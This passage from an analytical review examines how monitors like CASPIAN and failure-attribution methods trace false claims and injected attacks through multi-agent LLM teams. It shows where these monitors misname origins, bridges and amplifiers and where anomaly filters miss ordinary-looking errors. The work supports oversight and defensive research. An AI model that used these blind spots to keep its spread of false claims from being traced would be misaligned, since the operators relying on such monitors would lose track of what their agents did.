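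The bridge formula has a different flaw. An amplifier must receive the claim before spreading it and then has a large outflow, so its product is also high. A longer window makes this worse, because each repetition of the later turn adds 2.76 to M's bridge score but only 1.56 to B's. Rescaling wouldn't correct the result, since M would still lead B by 2.52 to 2.37.

The formula multiplies an agent's total outgoing influence by its total incoming influence, so it can name a hub as the bridge even if the agents that spread the false claim dealt with each other directly. A coordinator that sends influence of 0.5 to each of eight workers and receives 0.3 from each scores 4.0 × 2.4 = 9.6 every turn. An agent that receives the claim through one arrow of 0.9 and passes it on through one arrow of 0.8 scores only 0.72.

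Venkatesh and colleagues also say that bridges are hard to find because of hubs. Yet they suggest that CrewAI's central coordination makes its bridges slightly easier to find than AutoGen's. Both can be true, because when all messages pass through a coordinator, the hub is often the bridge. But their accuracy figures show no consistent advantage for CrewAI. CASPIAN found the bridge more often in CrewAI than in AutoGen on ACIArena (72.0% against 71.0%) but less often on TAMAS (72.5% against 73.4%).

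The order in which agents become active might separate the roles better than the amount of influence each agent has. In the same researchers' measurements, the origin became active first, then the bridge, then the amplifier, then the remaining agents. This order held for attacks through messages, attacks through tools and memory, and coordinated attacks. But if the researchers assigned the roles with CASPIAN's formulas, the origin's early activity would partly result from how the role is defined.

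In the six-agent example, B's inflow rises at onset and M's rises one turn later, so a rule that orders agents by when they first received strong influence would order them correctly. In an abrupt cascade, B and M could both receive the claim within one turn, and the monitor would then need the sequence of individual events to order them.

### When the onset comes too early or too late

The origin formula uses only the onset turn, so the result depends on CASPIAN finding the right one. In the later turn of the example, the rescaled outflow is 1.47 for M, 1.06 for B and 1.02 for O. If CASPIAN took that turn as the onset, it would name M as the origin.

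Rescaling adds to this risk for agents that broadcast. Suppose an agent influences k readers with the same strength w, and those readers have no other incoming arrows. Each arrow's weight becomes w / √(kw × w) = 1/√k, and the k weights add up to √k. The strength w cancels out, so the agent's score depends only on its number of readers.

In the castings example, the report writer sends its briefing to six colleagues in turn 3. If those colleagues have no other incoming arrows, the report writer's rescaled outflow is √6, or about 2.45. The research agent has influenced only the planner, so its rescaled outflow can't exceed 1. A monitor that put the onset in turn 3 would name the report writer as the origin, even if the arrow from the research agent to the planner were still in the graph.

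The true origin may also have left by then. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied groups of agents that had to combine separate pieces of evidence to work out a fact. When an agent that held key evidence lied, honest agents sometimes kept relaying its false evidence after it had left. A monitor that looks only at a turn after the departure will name an honest agent instead of the liar, because the liar no longer has any outflow.

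*When Truth Is Distributed* recommends distinguishing first-hand evidence from repeated claims. A log can do this by recording whether each claim came directly from a tool or user or was relayed by another agent. In the castings example, only the research agent's entry would initially count as first-hand. The colleague who later checked the supplier's page would also have first-hand evidence, but for the correct figure.

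An immediate alarm has the opposite problem, because CASPIAN takes all three roles from the onset turn. In the six-agent example, O would be both origin and amplifier, and O and B would tie for the bridge with scores of 0.65. M hasn't received the claim at that point, so no formula could identify it as the amplifier from the cascade's behaviour. At most, the monitor could use the fact that many agents usually read M's output to predict that M would amplify the claim. An operator who relies on the roles assigned at an immediate alarm should recompute them after each further turn.

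### Recovering the path

CASPIAN also reports the routes the cascade took. It records the highest strength each rescaled arrow reached between onset and confirmation. It then ranks the possible paths by their weakest arrow, as in the weak-link test, and reports the strongest few.

In the six-agent example, the strongest values are 0.69 from O to B, 0.67 from B to M, and 0.44 from M to each of X, Y and Z. The path O→B→M therefore has a strength of 0.67, and O→B→M→X has a strength of 0.44.

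Adding an arrow never raises a path's weakest value, so a path can't rank above the strongest arrow it contains. If the ranking allows paths of any length, O→B comes first with 0.69, followed by B→M and O→B→M, which tie at 0.67. The cascade took three longer paths, from O through B and M to X, Y and Z, and none of them ranks in the top three.

A minimum length of three arrows would solve this problem here. The three true paths would rank first, at 0.44, because every other path of three arrows includes a background arrow with a strength of at most 0.20. But an operator doesn't know the right length in advance. Another option is to keep extending a path while the next arrow is stronger than a set threshold, and to report only the full path. A threshold of 0.30 would recover all three true paths.

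The printed rule also limits the length of a path, which can exclude the correct answer. A path may have no more arrows than the graph's diameter, which is the number of steps on the shortest route between the two agents furthest apart. In the example, every agent can influence every other directly, so the diameter is 1 and CASPIAN can report only single arrows. The same applies to a group chat in which all agents see all messages. In a team where workers communicate only through a coordinator, the diameter is 2. These limits are too strict because false claims don't have to take the shortest route.

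The highest strengths may also come from different turns. Suppose B influences M strongly in turn 1 and O influences B strongly in turn 3. CASPIAN could combine the two arrows into the path O→B→M, although B couldn't have passed on in turn 1 what it received in turn 3. A stricter method would allow only paths in which each step happens after the previous one, or in the same turn.

Venkatesh and colleagues measure the overlap between the top three paths and the true ones with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. Two sets of three paths that share two have an index of 2/4, or 0.5. The average index ranges from 0.626 for LLM Debate on ACIArena to 0.733 for AutoGen on TAMAS. A program that reported only single arrows could hardly match whole paths this well, so probably either their program follows a different length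 rule from the one printed in the paper or the index compares individual arrows.

CASPIAN correctly identifies the main channel of each path in 80.2% to 89.2% of cases, depending on the benchmark and framework. But reporting only one channel per path can hide an important step. In the castings example, if messages carried most of the influence, CASPIAN would label the whole path as message-based, and an operator might overlook the memory entry.

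### How often the names are right

Venkatesh and colleagues tested role identification in three of their four frameworks, leaving out MetaGPT. The table shows the share of cascades in which CASPIAN's first choice was correct, followed by the product of the three shares.

| Benchmark and framework | Origin | Bridge | Amplifier | All three, as reported | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
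| TAMAS, AutoGen | 0.860 | 0.734 | 0.807 | 0.509 | 0.5094 |
| TAMAS, CrewAI | 0.794 | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.435 | 0.4352 |
| TAMAS, LLM Debate | 0.743 | 0.680 | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.3648 |
| ACIArena, AutoGen | 0.832 | 0.710 | 0.778 | 0.459 | 0.4596 |
| ACIArena, CrewAI | 0.789 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.410 | 0.4107 |
| ACIArena, LLM Debate | 0.728 | 0.650 | 0.689 | 0.326 | 0.3260 |

The origin is the easiest role to identify and the bridge is usually the hardest. Accuracy is lowest in LLM Debate.

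In all six rows, the product of the three shares, truncated to three decimals, equals the reported figure for all three roles. The researchers most likely multiplied the shares instead of counting the cascades in which all three names were correct. Multiplying is valid only if mistakes about one role are unrelated to mistakes about the others. That is unlikely here, because CASPIAN takes all three names from the same graph, and in the six-agent example the same two agents cause both mistakes. Even if mistakes were unrelated, a count over at most 300 attacks would typically differ from the product by a percentage point or more.

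The true figures could be much higher or lower. In AutoGen on TAMAS, CASPIAN got the origin wrong in 14.0% of cascades, the bridge in 26.6% and the amplifier in 19.3%. If no cascade had more than one of these mistakes, CASPIAN would have named all three agents correctly in 40.1% of cascades. If the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, it would have done so in 73.4%. For LLM Debate on ACIArena, the same calculation gives a range from 6.7% to 65.0%.

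These results cover only successful cascades, and CASPIAN names the roles when it detects one, so the figures don't show how often an operator would get a correct name after an attack. If CASPIAN detects 85 of 100 cascades and names the right origin in 86% of those, the operator gets the right name for 73. The formulas also name three agents after a false alarm.

The researchers don't compare the formulas with simpler methods. TAMAS teams have four agents, so a random guess would be right at least a quarter of the time. A stronger baseline would be to always name the agent that most often holds each role in a given framework. If attacks usually enter through the same agent, this could work well without an influence graph.

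When several agents qualify for a role, Venkatesh and colleagues also count CASPIAN's first choice as correct if it is any one of them. This is reasonable for equivalent paths, but it makes the test easier. With two valid origins among four agents, a random guess is right half the time. CASPIAN can also get full marks for naming only one of two colluding attackers.

The researchers also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the correct agent is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. For amplifiers in AutoGen on TAMAS, the average is 0.843. Correct first choices account for 0.807 of this, which leaves 0.036 for all other cascades. The correct agent was therefore second in at most 7.2% of cascades, so an operator who checked the top two names would find the amplifier in at most 87.9% of cascades.

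That average is also too low for a team of four. The correct agent ranks fourth at worst, so a case with a wrong first choice still earns at least 0.25 points, and the average should be at least 0.855. Either some teams had more than four agents or the program gave no points for some low ranks.

The accuracy for amplifiers and bridges is still much better than the six-agent example suggests. One possible reason is that in small teams one agent often holds several roles. If an attack enters through a coordinator that instructs all the others, the source and the hub are the same agent, so the amplifier formula's bias toward sources doesn't reduce accuracy. The background influence may also be more uneven in real teams than in the example. The published accuracy doesn't separate cascades in which one agent held several roles from those in which three agents held one each.

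### Older measures of brokerage and spreading power

Researchers have studied similar roles in human and other networks for decades. Their measures help explain CASPIAN's mistakes, and some could supplement its formulas.

Betweenness centrality, the most common measure of brokerage, counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node. If two nodes have several equally short paths between them, each path counts as a fraction. In the six-agent example, if we count only the arrows that carried the false claim, B lies on the paths from O to M, X, Y and Z, so it scores 4. M lies on the paths from both O and B to X, Y and Z, so it scores 6. Betweenness therefore wrongly ranks M above B, as CASPIAN's bridge formula does.

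A measure that takes group boundaries into account does better. The sociologists Gould and Fernandez distinguish five kinds of broker according to whom they connect. A coordinator connects two members of its own group. A representative passes something from its group to an outsider, and a gatekeeper passes something from an outsider to its group. An itinerant broker connects two members of a group it doesn't belong to, and a liaison connects two groups without belonging to either.

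Zádor, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *A Weighted and Normalized Gould–Fernandez brokerage measure*, extended this method to arrows of different strengths. They treat the inverse of an arrow's strength as a distance, so strong arrows are short. An agent is a broker between two others if the route through it is shorter than the direct one:

1/z(q→r) + 1/z(r→s) < 1/z(q→s)

Here z is the strength of an arrow and r is the possible broker between q and s. For the route from O through B to M in the later turn, the left side is 1/0.9 + 1/0.8 = 2.36 and the right side is 1/0.1 = 10. B is therefore a broker, and it is a representative because it passes the claim out of its own team. M counts as a gatekeeper three times because it passes the claim from B to three members of its own team. No other agent qualifies as a broker, since any route with a background arrow is longer than 10.

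An operator looking for the agent that carried the claim out of the first team would correctly get B, even though M has more brokered connections in total, by three to one. Zádor and colleagues also divide each count by the highest possible count for that role, to make groups of different sizes comparable. B scores 1/4 as a representative and M scores 3/6 as a gatekeeper, so the operator has to choose a role first, not just look for the highest score. The operator also has to know the groups in advance. If every agent is its own group, every broker is a liaison, and the method can't distinguish between roles.

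Other measures are used to predict how far something will spread from each node. In *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010) simulated epidemics on real networks, including friendships on LiveJournal and contacts between hospital patients in Sweden. They found that nodes in the core of a network spread infections further than hubs at the edge, even if the core nodes had fewer links. Many hubs at the edge were poor spreaders, although many researchers had assumed that the best spreaders were hubs or nodes with high betweenness.

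They located the core with k-shell decomposition, which removes all nodes with only one link, repeats this until no such nodes are left, then does the same for nodes with two links, and so on. The last nodes to be removed form the core. *Core-like groups result in invalidation of identifying super-spreader by k-shell decomposition* (2014) describes an exception, in which groups that resemble a core cause the method to give wrong results.

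For a small team, k-shell decomposition is usually too coarse. In the six-agent example, the links that carried the claim form a tree, so the method removes all six agents in its first stage. If the background links are included, each agent has five links, so all six again end up in the same shell.

Katz centrality is better suited to a small graph. It counts all paths that start at a node and multiplies the weight of a path by a damping factor α, between 0 and 1, for each step. Using only the arrows that carried the false claim, each with a strength of 1, the scores are:

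O: α + α² + 3α³

B: α + 3α²

M: 3α

With α = 0.5, the scores are 1.13 for O, 1.25 for B and 1.50 for M, so M ranks first. With α = 0.9, they are 3.90, 3.33 and 2.70, so O ranks first. The order reverses at α = 2/3, where all three scores are equal. The amplifier ranks first when α is low because the score then depends mostly on immediate readers. Raising α gives more weight to readers further downstream, which moves the origin into first place. B never ranks above both of the others.

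The best measure also depends on the task in large networks. *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (Bi, Jiao and Zhou, 2025) compared 16 measures on 80 networks. LocalRank, which counts nodes in the surrounding neighbourhood, was among the best at finding the single most influential node. Collective Influence, which identifies nodes that hold the network together, was the worst at this but among the best at finding an influential set of 50 nodes.

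Across all 16 measures, the rankings for the two tasks had a correlation of −0.42. Bi and colleagues explain that the best individual spreaders tend to be close together and reach the same nodes, so a good set has to be more spread out. An operator choosing several agents to watch should therefore not simply pick those with the highest individual scores. The networks in this comparison had at least 110 nodes, and their links had no direction, so the exact rankings may not apply to teams of agents.

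*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash formed their own network and then exchanged information for five rounds. Hallucinations that began with central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those that began at the edge often stayed contained. Prominent agents could also amplify true information if they were reliable. Centrality can therefore show in advance which agents could amplify an error, but not whether they did so in a particular cascade.

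### Reporting shared, combined and missing roles

CASPIAN's output is a single name for each role, but real cascades don't always fit this format. A report on the castings cascade could instead connect each role to events in the log:

| Role | Agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Research agent | The supplier's page lists 4,000 castings, but the agent's memory entry says 40,000 |
| Bridge | Planner | It read the entry from memory and sent the figure to the other team in a message |
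| Second crossing | The colleague who wrote the figure back | It moved the claim from messages into the research team's memory in turn 4 |
| Amplifier | Report writer | Four agents acted on its briefing |

If one agent has two roles, the report should list it under both and give separate evidence for each. When a coordinator reads a malicious page and instructs six workers, the page is the evidence that it is an origin, and the workers' reuse of its instructions is the evidence that it is an amplifier. Without separate evidence, an operator couldn't distinguish this coordinator from O in the six-agent example, which got the amplifier label only because of its low inflow.

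If several agents share a role, the report should name them all. For example, two research agents that independently misread the same page are both origins, and two agents with four reusers each are both amplifiers. The number of reusers is also more informative than a rank, because it shows whether the next-ranked agent had three reusers or none.

A cascade can also lack an agent in one of these roles. If the origin broadcasts a claim to everyone and no other agent passes it on, there is no bridge. CASPIAN's formula still selects one, because some agent always has the largest product of outflow and inflow. A monitor should be able to report "none" when the log contains no crossing by a second agent.

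If the log doesn't contain such evidence, the report should give the leading candidates' scores and say that the names are estimates. In the example, O's amplifier score is only 6% higher than M's, a gap that chance correlations in a short run could easily produce. The report should list both agents as possible amplifiers until an investigator can check whose output the others used.

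## Finding the origin afterwards and testing whether it was the cause

CASPIAN assigns its three roles while the agents are still running. An investigator who works afterwards has more time, may have the complete transcript, and can rerun the episode to test a suspicion. But if the records are poor, the investigator may know only which agents ended up with the false claim.

### When the records show only who carries the claim

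If the log contains no times, and the investigator knows only which agents carry the claim and which agents can talk to each other, they can estimate the origin with rumour centrality, a method by Devavrat Shah and Tauhid Zaman. It scores each carrier by the number of orders in which the claim could have spread from it to all the other carriers. The carrier with the highest score is the best guess for the origin.

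In a simple example, a claim has infected five agents in a line but not the agents beyond either end. If the claim started at the left end, it spread right four times, so the agents can only have been infected in 1 order. If it started at the second agent, it spread left once and right three times. The left step could have come first, second, third or last, which gives 4 orders. If it started at the middle agent, it spread twice in each direction, which gives 6 orders. By symmetry, the fourth and fifth agents give 4 orders and 1 order, for a total of 16. If the claim was always equally likely to spread left or right next, and every agent was equally likely to be the origin, all 16 orders are equally likely. The probability that the middle agent was the origin is then 6/16, or 37.5%.

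For any network without loops, the count for agent v is

R(v) = n! / (T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₙ)

where n is the number of infected agents and each T belongs to one of them. An agent's T is the number of infected agents that the claim could reach only through that agent, including the agent itself, if it started at v. For the middle agent of the line, this gives 120 / (5 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 1) = 6.

Even the best guess of the origin is often wrong. In a line with 101 infected agents, the middle one is the origin with a probability of only 8%, and this probability approaches zero as the claim spreads. In an endless tree where every agent has three neighbours, the success rate instead settles at 25%. The guess is right if none of the three branches leading away from the origin holds more than half of the infected agents. In the long run, every division of the infected agents among the branches is equally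 likely, so each branch has a 1 in 4 chance of holding more than half. Two branches can't both do so, so the chance that none does is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. With more neighbours the success rate rises, but it never exceeds 1 − ln 2, or about 31%.

In the castings example, the seven carriers form a chain from the research agent through the planner to the report writer, which is linked to four colleagues. Rumour centrality counts the orders in which the claim could have spread from each agent to the other carriers. The count is 360 for the report writer, 144 for the planner, 60 for each colleague and 24 for the research agent. The method therefore ranks the amplifier first and the true origin last, because a claim that starts at a hub can spread in many orders. If the investigator also knew that each link carried information in only one direction, the research agent would be the only possible origin,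 since no other agent could have reached all the carriers.

### When the origin can't be identified

Zhan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Source Detection in Complex Networks*, review methods for finding where a spread began. They stress that no method can identify the origin when different origins would produce the same observations with the same probabilities. For example, if all five agents in a closed team carry a claim, a snapshot looks the same whichever agent started it. A different kind of record, such as when each agent first mentioned the claim, might help.

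The origin is also harder to find if it has since corrected itself. If the research agent rereads the supplier's page and fixes its entry, an investigator who considers only agents that still carry the false figure would exclude the true origin. The search also grows quickly if the claim may have had several origins. Among nine agents there are 9 possible single origins, 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. When the evidence fits several candidates, Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting all of them or their probabilities.

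They also warn that the best places to detect a cascade early are not necessarily the best for finding its source. Suppose five agents form a line, a claim spreads one agent per turn in each direction, and the operator can record its arrival at only two agents. If these are the second and fourth, one of them receives the claim within a turn, wherever it starts. But the claim reaches the second agent two turns before the fourth whether it starts at the first agent or the second, so the investigator can't tell these origins apart. If the operator records the two end agents instead, the first sighting can take up to two turns, but the investigator can identify the origin from which end the claim reached first and by how many turns, or from a tie if it started in the middle.

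Real agents don't pass claims on at a fixed speed, so arrival times are weaker evidence than in this example. An operator who can log every agent should therefore do so. The choice of observers matters most when some agents belong to another company or run outside the operator's logging.

### Finding the decisive error in a transcript

With a complete transcript, the search for the origin becomes what researchers call failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed task. Most studies look for the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

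i* = min { i : the run succeeds if step i is corrected }

In the castings example, this is the research agent's memory entry in turn 1. Correcting the planner's note would also have saved the contract, but the note came later.

The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts agreed on the responsible agent and step. Its hand-crafted part has 58 mostly long runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an orchestrator, and its algorithm-generated part has 126 shorter runs from automatically assembled teams. The simplest method gives a language model the whole transcript and asks it for the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) collects results for comparison, in which this method found the right step in 5.2% of the hand-crafted runs and 15.9% of the generated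 ones, compared with 4.2% and 19.1% for random guessing.

Liao and colleagues' own method, EMFA, first finds the step at which the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer. It traces the information in that step back to its sources, then goes forward and has a model mark where an error entered, changed or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same failed attempt. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

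*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on handoffs, the points where an agent uses an earlier message or result. For each step, it estimates which earlier steps that step depends on and examines up to two of them. It then classifies what the receiving agent did with the information, for example whether it misread a correct source, passed on an existing error or repaired one. In the castings case, the research agent misread a correct source and the planner passed on an existing error. A final judgment uses the whole transcript and these findings, and can select any step, including one without a finding.

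*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models do without such a system. The table compares the results, in percent. Jev is the model BLADE runs on. The Opus 5 figures cover only part of the benchmark, apparently 28 hand-crafted and 63 generated runs.

| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
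|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One prompt, in EMFA's comparison | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| One prompt, Jev | 50.0 | 24.1 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| BLADE, Jev | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| Direct prompting, Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. A single prompt to Jev finds as many decisive steps in the generated runs as EMFA does with GPT-4o, and Opus 5 does about as well as either specialised system. The differences between the best methods are also small. EMFA leads the next-best method by 3.45 percentage points in its comparison on the hand-crafted runs, which is two runs out of 58.

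### Planted errors and long runs

Guo and colleagues also tested BLADE on 1,044 runs from Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark whose creators inserted one error into each run. With Magentic-One, BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of these runs and a single prompt did in 78.7%. In the hand-crafted part of Who&When, whose failures arose naturally in the same framework, the figures were 31.0% and 24.1%.

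Planted errors are probably easier to find because they clash with the steps around them, although the runs in Who&When Pro also tend to be shorter. When BLADE found at a handoff that an agent had introduced an error, that step was the decisive one in 59.5% of cases in the Magentic-One runs with planted errors, but in only 11.9% in Who&When. High accuracy on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method could find a mistake that wasn't planted, like the misread capacity.

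With all five groups of runs weighted equally, BLADE found the decisive step in 57.6% of cases, compared with 52.0% for a single prompt (95% confidence interval for the gain: 2.8 to 8.6 points). Its map of dependencies helped in some groups and slightly hurt in another. Adding findings about how agents used their sources improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four groups where the researchers tested this. It is therefore more useful to know whether the planner copied the research agent's entry correctly than to know that it read the entry.

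*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs with natural errors, each labelled by people. The runs average 156 steps, and the median run continues for 48 steps after the decisive error. In one example, an agent planning a trip mistakes the price of one night for the total price of two. Later agents check the budget and correct a different error in it, but the wrong price stays in the final plan.

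On these runs, five existing methods found the right step only 2.8% to 13.2% of the time, compared with 30.4% to 36.4% on the Who&When runs using the same model. The researchers' own method, RCTA, reached 24.1%. It summarises the run in segments to find suspicious steps, retrieves their original text, and adds the instructions that the agents had received. A model then decides whether an agent made the error itself or followed a faulty instruction. On a sample of 200 runs, RCTA reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, so stronger models don't solve the problem.

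### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

The most obvious reason agents are easier to identify than steps is that there are fewer of them. A team of five agents may take 150 steps, and because each agent acts many times, an investigator can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Agent accuracy can also make a method look better than it is. In *LongRCA Bench*, always naming the role most often at fault in each source of runs would be right 40.3% of the time, without reading any transcripts. RCTA's accuracy of 51.1% is only about 11 points higher.

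People also disagree about the step. When two annotators independently labelled the same run, they named the same role in 66.1% of cases and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases, their chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Many runs contain a vague instruction, an agent that interprets it badly and a checker that misses the result, and a reasonable person could blame any of them. The correct answer also depends on how the run is logged. In the trip example, a single output by the agent contains five steps with the same mistake, and only the first counts as correct.

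Some models may also encode the location of the error internally without giving it in their answers. Zheng and colleagues ran transcripts through seven small open models and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the decisive step from those numbers. With Qwen 7B, the probe identified 47.6% of the decisive steps in the generated runs, while the model's own answers identified at most 14.3%.

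The researchers also tried to get the models to output the step they had located. They identified attention heads (the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use) that often attended to the decisive step. They then fed the step these heads chose into other heads that shape the answer, which raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2%. This shows that some of the relevant information was present and usable. The probe's score is harder to interpret, because the probe learned from labelled runs and may have picked up regularities of the benchmark, such as how early in a run errors usually occur.

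### Detecting unusual steps before assigning blame

Long transcripts make attribution harder partly because most of the text has nothing to do with the error. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces DuoTrace, a system that filters the transcript before a language model judges it. DuoTrace learns what successful runs look like and passes on only the steps that differ from them, with their immediate context.

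1. To obtain enough successful runs, a language model attempts tasks from several benchmarks. The researchers keep only attempts whose result they can verify, and they also train on partial runs, each leading from the start to one step.
2. DuoTrace arranges each run as a tree in which every step hangs below the step that called it. It describes a step by its agent, its operation and its text, as well as by how the text relates to the task and to the steps above.
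3. A neural network combines each step's description with those of the steps below it, compresses the result and tries to reconstruct the original description. It also predicts how many tokens the step used. Because it has seen only successful runs, it should reconstruct unusual steps poorly.
4. DuoTrace scores the steps, keeps the top 20% with the steps directly above and below them, and passes this shortened record to a judge.

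The score is meant to favour the start of a problem over its consequences:

R = Z + α × max(0, Z − Zₚ)

Here Z measures how unusual a step is compared with the rest of the run, Zₚ is the same value for the step above it, and α sets the weight of a sudden increase. Suppose α is 0.5, a step has Z = 1.5, and the step above it is ordinary, with Z = 0.1. The step scores 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2. If the next step is more unusual, with Z = 1.8, it scores only 1.8 + 0.15 = 1.95, because the step above it was already unusual.

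Adding DuoTrace to six methods raised the share of agents they identified correctly on Who&When by an average of 11.2 percentage points, and the share of steps by 7.7. The table shows results for three of the six methods on the whole benchmark, in percent.

| Judge | Agent, alone | Agent, with DuoTrace | Step, alone | Step, with DuoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct prompt | 44.6 | 62.5 | 16.3 | 29.9 |
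| Claude Sonnet 4, direct prompt | 50.5 | 58.1 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| CORRECT, using Qwen3.5-plus | 62.5 | 72.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The CORRECT method compares a transcript with errors from earlier runs. With DuoTrace, it found the right step in 31.0% of the hand-crafted runs and 58.7% of the generated ones.

The filter rarely loses the correct step, which was among the top 20% in 53 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (91.4%). But the best judge named it in only 18 of those. Most mistakes therefore happen when the judge chooses among the suspicious steps, and a better filter could prevent few of them.

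Removing either half of a step's description made the correct step harder to find. The correct step was among the top 20% in only 60.3% of hand-crafted runs without the features that describe the meaning of the text, and in 70.7% without the tree structure. Leaving out the verified successful attempts also reduced the figure to 70.7%.

DuoTrace improved all four methods tested on other benchmarks. With CORRECT, the share of correct steps rose from 21.4% to 30.1% on AgentErrorBench and from 9.4% to 22.9% on part of *LongRCA Bench*. DuoTrace also brought gains on runs in which a step could have several parents, which it has to convert into trees, but the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 21 runs. The 20% cutoff gave the best results on both parts of Who&When. If the researchers chose it for that reason, the main results are somewhat optimistic.

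The researchers acknowledge that an unusual step isn't necessarily the cause of a failure. The filter can also miss an error that looks ordinary, such as "Annual capacity: 40,000", because a successful purchasing run would contain similar entries. Training data from runs verified as successful can still include errors, since an agent can make a mistake and still reach the right result. DuoTrace judges each step using the steps below it, so as described it works only on finished runs.

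### Replaying the run with one thing changed

Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but none of these methods corrects the error and runs the agents again. EMFA asks a model to judge what would have happened. AgentLocate, from *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026), does the same and has several models review the first judgment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this isn't enough, because nobody can tell from a completed transcript whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

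Recorded runs can make a channel look especially dangerous just because more attacks use it. In one collection of attacks on agents, responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks in the labelled tasks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of all the labelled tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high through online services as through local files, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference. Counting which channel carried the most cascades, without counting how much traffic each channel carries, could mislead an operator in the same way.

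Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose counterfactual replay, which in the castings case would work like this:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the report writer read the planner's note, including files, databases and random-number generators.
2. Let an unchanged copy continue, and check that it behaves like the original run.
3. In another copy, change the planner's note from 40,000 to 4,000 and leave everything else alone.
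4. Let both versions continue, several times each unless the replay is exact, and compare how often an agent cancels the backup supplier.

The change in step 3 depends on the explanation under test. The investigator can correct an error to test whether it mattered, or keep the text and attribute it to a different source to test whether the source mattered. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, changing whether a wrong claim appeared as a model's own thought or as input from elsewhere raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. The investigator can also replace the history with neutral text of the same length to test whether length alone caused the problem. Another option is to insert an error into a successful run.

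The restored state has to match the edited history. If the investigator corrects the note but restores a state in which the backup supplier has already received its cancellation, the agents see a history and a world that could not have occurred together. The replay then measures only the effect of what the agents read from that point on. To measure the full effect of the error, the replay has to start before the cancellation.

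### Checking the replay and repeating it

Restoring a state exactly is hard because a snapshot can leave out something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where a tool sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program so the model couldn't cause any differences. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the snapshots included it, all copies matched the original.

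An investigator would have missed the problem by comparing the copies only with each other, or by looking only at final results, which never differed. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change the behaviour of a real model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several existing systems that replay agent runs, but none with a reported measurement of its rate of agreement with the original.

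Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers, because the same input can produce different outputs. The investigator then has to compare how often the failure occurs with the original message and with a corrected one. Suppose the purchasing team cancels the backup supplier in half of all runs, whatever the planner writes. An investigator who corrects the planner's note, runs the agents once and compares the result with the recorded failure would wrongly blame the planner half the time. Rerunning the unchanged version several times would show that the failure often disappears without any correction.

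A small number of runs can reveal only large effects. Suppose an agent cancels the supplier in 4 of 5 unchanged runs and 1 of 5 corrected ones. If the correction had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 10% of the time. If the agent instead cancelled in 16 of 20 unchanged runs and 4 of 20 corrected ones, that probability would be below 1 in 5,000.

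Xia and colleagues object that replay can give unstable answers, because changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents. Repeating the replay partly addresses this by averaging over the different courses a run can take, but it doesn't determine what counts as a minimal correction. For example, an investigator could reasonably change the planner's note to 4,000 or to "capacity unknown, please check", and the two corrections may lead to different results.

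### When two errors would each have been enough

Counterfactual tests are known to miss causes when either of two errors would be enough to produce the failure. Suppose two research agents independently misread the supplier's page and both report 40,000 to the purchasing team. If either report alone would lead to the cancellation, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, so a replay that tests the agents one at a time would wrongly find that neither caused it. Two errors can also cause a failure only in combination, such as a wrong figure and a checker that skips its check, in which case correcting either one would prevent the failure.

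| What the investigator corrects | Either error is enough | Both errors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first error | The run fails | The run succeeds |
| Only the second error | The run fails | The run succeeds |
| Both errors | The run succeeds | The run succeeds |

Under the standard definition, a run has no decisive error if either of two errors alone would make it fail, because correcting just one doesn't prevent the failure. If it takes both errors to make the run fail, only the earlier one is decisive, although the later one was equally necessary.

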